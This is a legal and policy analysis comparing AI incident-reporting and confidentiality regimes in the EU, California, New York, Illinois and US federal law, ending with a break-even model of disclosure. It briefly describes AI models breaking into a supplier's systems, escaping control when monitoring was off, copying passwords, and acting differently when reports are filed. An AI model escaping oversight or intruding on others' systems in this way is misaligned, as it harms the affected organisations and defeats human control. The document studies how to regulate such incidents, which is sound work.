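Some features of the Hugging Face break-in make it easier to bring under the Act. ABC Color's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed it to two models working together, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that it had not yet released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market by then, the AI Office could argue that its part in the attack makes the event reportable. That argument is weaker if the unreleased model was mainly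 responsible, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI held an internal research model chiefly responsible.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An escape that involved only an unreleased model and did no lasting damage would be a much harder case, because it is unclear whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models or incidents without lasting damage.

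On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after the Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions include how many incidents happened and where they affected the EU, according to a report summarised by Uuk. If the reporting duty in Article 55 had worked as a reader might expect, the Commission would already have had a count of incidents.

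### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which OpenAI has signed. Commitment 9 of the relevant chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines in days, most of which match those in Article 73.

| What the incident led to | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code, general-purpose models |
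|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also has a two-day limit for a "widespread infringement", a breach of the law that harms people in several member states.

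The row for cybersecurity breaches has no counterpart in Article 3(49). The drafters evidently expected companies to report such breaches, but a deadline in a voluntary code can't widen a definition in the Act. A signatory could therefore argue that a break-in with no serious consequences wasn't a "serious incident" and that the five-day deadline didn't apply. If the duty applied to the invented case, a developer that discovered the intrusion on 11 March would have to report it by 16 March, ten days before the last date in the Californian timetable.

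A complete report under the Code would also be far more useful than the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it must include the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. AI Office staff who read it would know whom to call and would have most of what another developer needs to test for the same fault, but the first report may contain much less.

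The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and its fields follow Commitment 9. Neither the template nor the Code makes a report public. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and Hennis thinks this may explain why a company would file a report that it was not clearly required to file. But that statement won't stop a claimant from using the facts in a report if it is ever disclosed.

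Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. They give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming any update. Officials might therefore see a new safeguard in the framework without receiving a report of the near miss that prompted it.

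These provisions refer to incidents involving a company's own models "or similar models". A developer can hardly take account of a rival's incident if the rival's report is confidential. The Code partly allows for this by also requiring signatories to consider relevant information that the AI Office communicates to them "directly or via public releases". The drafters therefore assumed that the AI Office would sometimes tell developers about risks, but they did not require it to, and in any case the Code binds companies, not the Commission.

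### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Under Samwald and colleagues' text, the AI Office will also apply Article 78 of the Act to whatever signatories send it.

Paragraph 1 requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, the private bodies that certify products, and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep information confidential. Its open-ended list of protected interests includes trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, and court or administrative proceedings. Developers remain free to publish their own information.

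The paragraph doesn't make everything in an official's files confidential, either. In *Baumeister* (2018), a case about German financial supervision, the Court of Justice held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not public and its disclosure is likely to harm somebody's legitimate interests or the working of the supervisory system. The court added that business information more than five years old is normally no longer secret. On that approach, the date alone of a break-in that newspapers have already described would be difficult to call confidential. Five years is a long time to wait for the other details, since by then developers may have retired the model and released several newer generations.

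There is no general public-interest exception. The closest provision is a reference to the EU's trade-secrets directive, which allows disclosure of a trade secret in certain cases, including to reveal wrongdoing in the general public interest. Legislators wrote those cases mainly for journalists and whistleblowers, and it is uncertain whether an official could rely on them to warn a hacked company. The reference also covers only trade secrets, not information that officials withhold to protect an investigation.

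Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. These rules protect companies against leaks, but a researcher who waits until a report is no longer sensitive could find that the authority has already deleted it.

Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. If police, border or asylum authorities use the high-risk system concerned and disclosure would endanger security, the recipient must consult both the authority that supplied the information and the body using the system before disclosing it. This will matter for some Article 73 reports but rarely for frontier developers.

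Paragraph 4 is the important provision for public warning. It preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties concerning the exchange of information and "the dissemination of warnings", but creates no new powers. An official who fears that calling the supplier would breach Article 78 can point to this paragraph. SB 53 has no similar provision.

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed with those regulators on adequate confidentiality. In principle, the AI Office could therefore send a report to Cal OES, although SB 53 does not expressly permit Cal OES to send reports to the AI Office.

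A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that Article 78 appears balanced but in practice creates a structural imbalance. It proposes giving regulators access to company information on confidential but enforceable terms. That would help regulators learn more, but it would do little for the supplier unless the regulators then used paragraph 4.

### Who has to warn the public

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires national market surveillance authorities to work with "a high level of transparency" and to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting end users' interests. They must still respect commercial and professional secrecy, and the words "they consider" give them a lot of discretion. Even so, an authority that learned of a dangerous flaw in a medical AI system would be expected to tell hospitals and patients something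 about it.

This duty is poorly suited to loss-of-control incidents. The supplier in the invented case isn't an end user, because it never used the developer's model, and a model in testing has no end users. The regulation comes from product safety law, where the person at risk is normally the buyer.

The AI Office's position is less clear. According to Mondaq, the office oversees general-purpose models and also AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model, such as a chatbot running on its developer's own model. It supervises those systems much as a market surveillance authority would, so there is a reasonable case that the duty in Article 17 applies to it there. For the models themselves, the Act does not expressly require the office to publish incident reports, issue a summary or warn an affected organisation. Nor does the Act forbid a general warning that reveals nothing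 confidential, so the office probably may issue one.

The Commission has disclosed little so far. In July 2026, ABC Color reported, it confirmed that OpenAI had notified it about the Hugging Face attack, but its spokesperson declined to give details of the exchange. According to The Next Web, he later confirmed the report about the wiki but would not say when it had arrived, although the date is needed to judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". According to Uuk, the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including incidents, on 16 November to the Act's Advisory Forum, whose members come from companies and civil society. Members involved in applying the Act are presumably bound by Article 78 themselves, so the presentation did not make the information public.

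Outsiders can give regulators information more easily than they can get it from them. Help Net Security describes an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and a separate one for companies that build on another firm's model and suspect that firm of breaking the rules. The general complaints tool does not cover the obligations in Articles 53 to 55, so the supplier could not use it if it believed a developer had failed to report a serious incident. It could use the channel for companies only if it built on that developer's model.

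### Asking the Commission for a report

A journalist can request an incident report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. The law covers documents the Commission holds, including those companies have sent it, and EU citizens and residents don't have to explain why they want them. It doesn't cover the files of national authorities, which release or withhold Article 73 reports under their own countries' laws.

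The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15. An applicant who is refused has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider, and the Commission then has the same time limits again. If both sides use all their time, the process takes 75 working days, or 15 weeks. If a journalist had applied on 17 March, the day after the AI Office received the report in the invented case, the final answer might have come at the end of June, or later with public holidays. The journalist could then have gone to the EU's General Court or complained to the European Ombudsman. This procedure can hold the Commission to account, but it is far too slow to warn the public.

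Article 4 of the regulation lists the grounds for refusal. Several could apply to different parts of the same report.

| Ground for refusal | Can a public interest override it? | What it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Public security | No | Weaknesses that an attacker could still use |
| Privacy of individuals | No | Names of engineers or victims |
| Commercial interests | Yes | Training methods, design of monitoring tools |
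| Inspections, investigations and audits | Yes | Much of the report while the AI Office examines the developer's conduct |
| The Commission's own decision-making | Yes | Internal assessments of the report |

To withhold a document, the Commission must normally show how disclosure would specifically harm the protected interest, and the risk must be foreseeable rather than hypothetical. If only part of a document is sensitive, it must release the rest. An exception lasts only as long as the content justifies it, whereas California's exemption has no such limit. A report that the Commission may withhold this year could therefore become available once the developer has repaired the fault.

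An "overriding public interest" can defeat the grounds in the last three rows. The applicant must give specific reasons, which is difficult without having seen the document. In *LPN* (2013), a Portuguese environmental group sought documents about the Commission's inquiry into a dam, and the Court of Justice held that general appeals to transparency were not enough. A journalist would do better to argue that other developers are running similar models without knowing of a particular fault. But the more technical the fault, the more likely the Commission is to invoke public security, a ground that no public interest can override.

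### Presumptions of confidentiality

EU courts also let institutions such as the Commission presume that disclosing some categories of document would do harm, and refuse access without examining each document. Unless the applicant rebuts the presumption, the institution does not have to release the harmless parts either. The Court of Justice accepted this for state-aid files in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), and later for merger, cartel and infringement files. A common reason was that each field already had its own rules on who could see the file, which a general right of access would have undermined.

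The Commission could make a similar argument for AI incident reports, citing Article 78 and the possibility that a report will lead to an investigation and a fine. The argument is stronger once an investigation has begun. A routine mandatory report resembles a safety record more than an investigator's file, and courts have protected safety records less. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report. The Court of Justice refused to apply a presumption of confidentiality and expected the company to explain concretely how disclosure would harm it. The Court also held that institutions may choose not to rely on such a presumption, so even if the courts allowed one for AI incidents, the AI Office could examine a report and release the parts that were safe to disclose.

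No court or Ombudsman decision on an AI incident report appears to be public yet. The closest recent dispute concerned a risk assessment that the social media company X sent to the Commission in September 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*, the Commission refused access, relying on a broad presumption against disclosure. It also argued that it could not itself judge which parts were commercially sensitive and that the applicant had only a private interest. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho rejected all these arguments and found maladministration. The Ombudsman's findings are not binding, and the Commission did not follow her recommendation to assess the report for release.

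Part of Anjinho's reasoning would also apply to AI incident reports. Commission staff have to judge for themselves whether a passage is commercially sensitive, and scrutiny of a powerful company is in the public interest. But she also relied on the Digital Services Act's requirement that platforms eventually publish their risk reports. The AI Act has no such requirement for incident reports, so the Commission would be in a better position to withhold them than it was with X.

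An applicant might therefore have more success asking only for the dates on which the AI Office received incident reports. Those dates would reveal no trade secrets or computer security weaknesses, and it would be hard to explain how disclosing them could damage an investigation. The regulation covers only existing documents, so the applicant would have to request a register entry or an acknowledgement of receipt. Either would at least show how long a developer took to report, which the Commission's spokesperson declined to disclose about the wiki.

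## New York, Illinois and United States federal law

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so the hypothetical break-in at the software supplier, which injured nobody, would probably go unreported in all three states. Their laws give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and neither lets the public request the reports.

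### The two state laws

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), New York's reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Illinois developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, so the Attorney General, who can sue for a penalty, sees the report as early as the agency does.

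| Law | Reporting deadline | Records exemption | Permitted recipients | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use, including copies sent to other government bodies | Any other governmental entity, at the office's discretion | Anonymized yearly report to the Governor and legislative leaders, from 1 January 2028 |
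| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, employees' reports, unredacted audits and auditors' papers | General Assembly, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Anonymized yearly report to the General Assembly and Governor, by 1 January 2029; redacted audit reports on developers' websites |

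In both states, the 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't extend the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. Both states require as little information in the report as California does.

New York's law favors sharing reports with other authorities more than Illinois's does. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the office send a report to "other governmental entities", a term broad enough to include Cal OES and perhaps the European AI Office. The office should weigh factors including the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with others. It "may" also consider trade secrets and security, whereas officials in Illinois and California must "strongly consider" them.

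The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* claims that the act "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's law. That is true for governments. The office may consider the need to coordinate with "other entities", which could mean companies, but it can transmit reports only to public bodies. As in California, an official who wanted to warn the supplier would have to do so without handing over the report, and the act doesn't say whether such a warning is allowed.

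The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* justifies reporting in its findings on the ground that it "enables the government to monitor effectively" for dangerous capabilities. The findings also mention an intent to create more transparency, but don't specify for whom.

New York's office could, without a new statute, make developers publish an account of each incident once they have fixed the fault. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) reproduces a clause that lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information gathered after a critical safety incident. The records exemption covers reports submitted to the office, and an account written for the public is a different document, though developers might object that such a rule defeats the exemption. California's law has no comparable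 clause letting Cal OES require publication.

### Audits and long waits in Illinois

The audit may be the most useful public document in Illinois. From 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and must post a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework, which has to cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A candid auditor could therefore reveal that a company's monitoring missed an intrusion for nine days. The auditor could also leave this out, because the audit covers the act's section on frameworks, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. The developer also chooses the redactions and must justify them, as in California.

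The act's exemption for employees' reports covers those "made under Section 30". In the earlier Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Section 30 concerns duties under other laws, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. If the final act keeps that numbering, the reference looks like a drafting mistake, and a whistleblower's report may lack the specific protection legislators intended, though Illinois's general exemptions might still cover it.

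The same version of the bill would have the state publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a yearly disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. Readers could use the list to see which large companies might be behind a supposedly anonymous figure. Smaller frontier developers, which must also report incidents, would not be on the list.

Faster filing does little to inform the public. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 1 January 2027 and reports it to both states on 4 January. New York's first yearly report is due 362 days after the filing, and Illinois's is due 728 days after. As in California, neither act expressly requires officials to publish the yearly report, and both exclude trade secrets and security details from it.

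### Requesting a report from a federal agency

California and Illinois expressly let officials send incident reports to the federal government, and New York's wording allows it too. Anyone can then request a federal agency's copy under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), subject to nine exemptions. A state's records exemption doesn't bind a federal agency, so a journalist whom Cal OES has refused could ask the agency for its copy.

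The agency would probably rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" obtained from outside the government. For 45 years, the word "confidential" made it harder for companies to keep their information from being released. Under *National Parks* (1974), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, an agency generally had to show that release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. Later decisions limited this test to information that companies had to submit, such as the contents of a mandatory incident report.

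The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. A trial court ordered the figures released after finding that publication wouldn't do the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning, private or secret, and covers information at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is essential. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the minority, would still have required that release cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

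The change makes it easier to keep AI incident reports confidential. Under the old test, a developer would have had to explain how a rival could use the fact that a model had entered a supplier's computers, and embarrassment would not have been enough. Under the new test, the developer mainly needs to show that it keeps such information private. State laws that promise confidentiality also help to establish the assurance of privacy.

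A requester could still argue for release. The information must be commercial or financial, and in *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information is not commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A description of a training method is clearly commercial, but the date on which a model entered someone else's server arguably isn't. A developer also can't claim that information is private if it has already posted it on its blog. FOIA requires agencies to release the parts of a document that no exemption covers. Since 2016 it has also required them to identify a foreseeable harm before withholding anything, unless another law prohibits release. Courts disagree about how much of the old competitive-harm test this requirement brings back.

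If Exemption 4 applies, the agency usually can't publish anyway. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to release confidential business information without legal authority, and courts have read it to cover roughly the same information as Exemption 4. New York's exemption, by contrast, only removes the public's right to demand a report.

Exemption 3 gives companies more certainty because it applies where another federal statute specifically protects a record, so the agency doesn't have to argue that the information is commercial or that releasing it would cause harm. The Department of Justice's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003) describes one such statute, which protects voluntarily submitted information about critical infrastructure, including the submitter's identity, if the submission carries a prescribed statement. An AI developer that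 told a covered agency about a threat to the power grid might be able to use this protection, though it would be poorly suited to a break-in at a small software company.

### What CIRCIA protects, and the warning it requires

Congress passed a much broader Exemption 3 statute in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

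Under CIRCIA, the organisation that suffers the attack has to file the report. In the invented case that would be the supplier, if it is large enough to be covered. Its 72 hours would start only when it reasonably believed that an incident had occurred, which could be weeks after the developer knew on 11 March. The supplier might also report an intruder without realising that it was an AI model.

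The confidentiality rules, in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, go further than those of any of the three states:

- FOIA doesn't reach the reports, and neither does any state, tribal or local records law.
- Courts may not admit a report as evidence or order its disclosure in a lawsuit, although the underlying logs and emails remain open to litigants.
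- Governments may not use information obtained solely from a report to regulate or punish the organisation that filed it, unless they expressly accept reports to CISA as a way of meeting their own reporting rules.
- CISA must conceal the identity of the victim when it gives information from a report to infrastructure operators or the public.

The same section requires CISA, on receiving a report, to check immediately for a connection to an ongoing threat or a security vulnerability. If there is one, CISA must use the report to "rapidly disseminate to appropriate stakeholders" anonymized threat indicators and defensive measures. The three state AI laws contain no such duty. CIRCIA shows that a law can keep reports confidential and still require the agency that receives them to warn others.

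It is harder to say how well this would work for AI. A threat indicator is typically something like a malicious internet address or the signature of a harmful file, and a list of those could help the supplier's customers check their own systems. But another AI developer would want to know which training conditions or monitoring gaps allowed the model to escape, and the supplier wouldn't have that information to report.

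None of these reporting duties is in force yet. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA missed its September target and on 1 October 2026 sent the final rule to the White House, where it was still under review on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies have complained that the 2024 proposal covers too many of them and duplicates other requirements. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

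### Federal duties and the White House accord

No federal statute appears to specifically require frontier developers to report AI incidents, but some federal rules could apply to an AI incident because of its effects. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that certain defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and that publicly traded companies must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC filing is public and is due within four business days of the company deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to investors.

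Officials have relied on voluntary arrangements with the leading developers instead. President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these commits a company to disclosing incidents to the public, other developers or affected organisations. An auditor would presumably hear about some incidents, but its contract would determine whether it could tell anyone. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that did not disclose an incident would face no legal penalty under it.

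In August the White House declined to release its framework for evaluating new AI models, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The reason for the secrecy was unclear, though national security was one possibility.

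Public access also depends on which part of the government a company talks to. FOIA covers federal agencies but not the President's closest advisers. If a developer described an incident only to them, the public would have no right to request the record until at least five years after the President left office.

### One incident, several authorities

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that it has lost control of a model already on sale in Europe and America, and that somebody has died. It must report to New York's office and to both recipients in Illinois by 4 March, to the EU's AI Office by 11 March if it follows the Code of Practice, and to Cal OES by 16 March under California's present deadline. Filing in one place doesn't excuse it from filing in the others. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that the duties in the RAISE Act are cumulative, and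 the Illinois bill contained the same clause.

Each authority then applies its own records law to its own copy, and no authority's rule automatically overrides the others'. A journalist's request would fail in the three states, but the journalist could also ask the European Commission, which would have to justify a refusal under EU rules. If one of the states had forwarded its report to the federal government, the journalist could also file a FOIA request. In principle, one successful request is enough, because no state's exemption stops anyone from republishing what another authority has released.

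Sharing between authorities favors strict confidentiality. A federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours, and CISA must follow the agency's confidentiality rules if they are stricter than its own. The European Commission needs a confidentiality agreement before it sends a confidential report to a regulator outside the EU. Officials elsewhere are also likely to send less to any office that might have to release it. A request to an authority under an open records law may therefore produce reports that developers filed there directly, but little that other authorities sent.

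A federal reporting rule could make incident reports even more secret. California, Illinois and New York all let a developer comply with a designated federal rule instead of the state's own reporting duty. CIRCIA would probably not qualify, because Congress didn't write it to deal with catastrophic AI risk. But if Congress passed an AI reporting law with CIRCIA's protections, developers could file a single federal report that was exempt from all records requests. New York would still receive each report, because the RAISE Act requires developers who use the federal route to send its office a copy at the same time, but California and Illinois have no such requirement.

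The yearly summaries will also be hard to combine. If California and New York each listed three incidents for the same year, the total could be anywhere from three to six, because the incidents would be anonymized and readers couldn't tell which ones appeared in both summaries.

None of these rules prevents the affected organisation from speaking publicly. If the supplier were publicly traded and the intrusion were serious enough to matter to investors, its SEC filing would make the basic facts public within days, while five authorities were still keeping the developer's account confidential.

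## Arguments and models for and against confidential reporting

The one-sentence justification for secrecy in SB 53 concerns public safety and the response to an incident. Researchers who design reporting systems usually start from candour instead, arguing that companies tell a regulator more when nobody can use the report against them.

### Candour

Suppose a developer finds that its model entered a supplier's computers because an engineer had switched off a monitoring tool to save money. If the supplier's lawyers will read the report, the developer's lawyers will draft it and may leave out the monitoring tool. A reliable promise of secrecy gives the developer less reason to omit this detail, and the regulator can at least learn that the tool matters. On this view, the public loses nothing from the promise, because without it nobody outside the company would have heard about the tool.

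*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a voluntary national reporting hub whose confidentiality Congress would guarantee by law. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) makes a very similar proposal and would let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems. ARI argues that existing AI incident databases, which lack legal guarantees, mostly collect incidents that the media have already covered. But the reason may instead be who contributes. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the best-known database come from civil society, and they would have little inside information to offer under any rules.

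Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that a reporting system has to be "incentive compatible", meaning that a company does better by reporting honestly than by keeping quiet. They suggest safe harbours, which protect a company from punishment if it reports promptly and openly, unless it was wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. They expect that without such incentives, even a legal duty to report may produce superficial compliance.

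Most of the evidence that confidentiality encourages candour concerns individuals rather than companies. Wei and Heim found that fear of being identified is a main reason people don't report, that this fear persists even in anonymous systems, and that a lack of confidentiality may also skew which kinds of incident people report. But they found little research on whether anonymity matters when the law requires companies to report. A nurse who reports a mistake may fear for her job, while a company worries about lawsuits and customers and has lawyers to advise it. Individual fears can still affect company reporting, because employees report less to their own employer when they know that it must pass on reports with names attached. Publicity could therefore reduce what the developer itself knows.

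Confidentiality may also fail to persuade companies to report. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system for near misses and had NASA, which doesn't regulate railroads, run it. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railroad companies took part, and that some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Companies evidently want something in return for their reports. Gailmard and colleagues suggest rewarding them with access to combined industry data, but an authority that shares nothing can't offer this.

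The candour argument also combines two protections that a law can grant separately: secrecy and a ban on using the report as evidence. CIRCIA grants both. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but doesn't ban their use in court, so the Attorney General could rely on a developer's own report when suing it. A legislature could instead publish reports and bar their use in court. Developers would still object, because people who didn't know they had been harmed could learn from a published report that they may have a claim.

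### Trade secrets, attackers, investigations and alarm

Critics sometimes underrate the case for protecting trade secrets. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts legal scholar Mark Lemley's argument that companies whose software secrets have legal protection will spend less on physical barriers such as encryption, and may share more as a result. A developer that trusts the law to protect its training methods can describe them fully to a regulator. Fear of exposure can lead companies to report less, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives gaps in verifying the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of under-reporting linked to intellectual property.

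*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* accepts part of the commercial argument for confidentiality. It concludes that companies can give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government stores it securely, and that publishing information competitors already know does a company little or no harm. Details such as the date of a break-in are seldom trade secrets, so the commercial argument justifies removing passages from a report but rarely withholding the whole document.

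*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) warns that if government AI safety institutes (AISIs) share detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies, they could spread knowledge of the companies' weaknesses and make it easier to steal a model. It judges such reports too sensitive even for a network of friendly governments, though the governments could perhaps share less detailed versions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes another risk, in which an attacker targets a company so that the mandatory report will reveal the company's confidential information.

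In ordinary computer security, researchers often tell the manufacturer about a flaw, give it time to issue a fix, and then publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends something similar for specific AI vulnerabilities, with advance notice to everyone who can fix them, and says that general descriptions of risks can be public. It also notes that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, often works on models from several companies. Keeping the first company's report secret can therefore leave the others exposed. But AI faults may not have a clean fix. Wei and Heim describe AI safety incidents as probabilistic and hard to correct in the model itself, so an embargo that lasts until the fix might never end.

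The California Legislature cited the risk that disclosure could harm the response to an incident. Early publicity can tip off an intruder who is still inside a system, or fix public attention on a cause that later turns out to be wrong. AI agents may also behave differently depending on whether someone files a report, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Investigators trying to reproduce a model's behaviour could have good reason not to describe their tests publicly beforehand. But these reasons for secrecy are temporary, and they seldom apply to a bare notice that an incident has happened.

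Published reports can also cause unfounded alarm. Gailmard and colleagues, who favour public access, concede that incident counts are a poor guide to risk unless readers know how heavily people use each system. Suppose developer A reports 10 incidents in a billion agent tasks and developer B reports 5 in 50 million. A headline based on the counts would make A look twice as bad, although B's rate was ten times higher. A developer with better monitoring would also find more incidents and therefore look worse. Publishing usage figures would correct for differences in use but not in monitoring. Secrecy corrects for neither, because officials who lack the same figures can also misread the counts.

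### What publicity adds

The most direct benefit of publicity is that other organisations can protect themselves. According to CISA figures cited by Gailmard and colleagues, a pilot programme begun in 2022 warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems and led to the mitigation of more than 3 million vulnerabilities. This example could also support confidentiality, since CISA contacted the organisations directly. But direct contact works only when officials can identify who is at risk. If an agent has copied passwords to accounts at many companies, there may be no complete list of the companies affected.

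Publicity also helps people notice missing reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that whistleblower programmes can make other AI rules more effective by uncovering companies that break them. A tip line can operate in confidence, but an employee who knows about an incident usually can't tell whether the employer reported it. The employee could check a public list of incident dates and types, even without the reports themselves.

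Confidential reporting makes it harder to hold the regulator accountable. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid inviting reports that might reflect badly on them, and a close relationship with AI companies could make officials too sympathetic to the companies. If Cal OES received five reports of the same fault and did nothing, no outsider could object. Legislators could inspect the files in confidence, but they would have to know there was something to look for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours public transparency partly because governments have limited resources and because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to identify harm.

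Researchers can find patterns too. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the RADAR project, a partnership between academics and regulators, found some adverse drug reactions faster than the US Food and Drug Administration did alone. The academics investigated individual cases and analysed incident data, so the project is stronger evidence for involving outside experts than for publishing incident files. A regulator could give selected researchers access under a confidentiality agreement, but it would then choose who checks its work.

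Publicity may also prevent incidents by making companies more careful. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. It also notes that some AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. Reporting to an authority may deter carelessness as well. Wei and Heim cite a study finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. This figure doesn't show whether secrecy matters, because some states, including California, make breach reports public.

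### A break-even model

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. Let v be the value of a report to the regulator, b the added value if everyone learns of it, and r the share of incidents that developers report. Confidentiality is better only if

r(confidential) × v > r(public) × (v + b).

Suppose developers would report 80% of incidents in confidence but only 50% in public. These percentages are invented, as are the others used with the model. At these rates, confidentiality is better only if 0.8v is greater than 0.5v + 0.5b, or b is less than 0.6v. Publishing is better if outsiders would gain more than 60% of what the regulator gains from a report, even though developers report fewer incidents.

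In a mixed design, the regulator receives the full report and publishes a version that doesn't identify the developer. If developers report 75% of incidents under this system and the published version preserves half of b, the design scores 0.75 × (v + 0.5b).

| Added value of publicity | Confidential | Public | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1v | 0.80v | 0.55v | 0.79v |
| b = 0.5v | 0.80v | 0.75v | 0.94v |
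| b = v | 0.80v | 1.00v | 1.125v |
| b = 3v | 0.80v | 2.00v | 1.88v |

With these numbers, the mixed design is best when b is between about 0.13v and 2v. That result depends heavily on how much of b the published version preserves. If it preserves only a tenth, the mixed design scores 0.825v at b = v, barely better than complete confidentiality and well below full publication. A yearly count of incidents might preserve even less.

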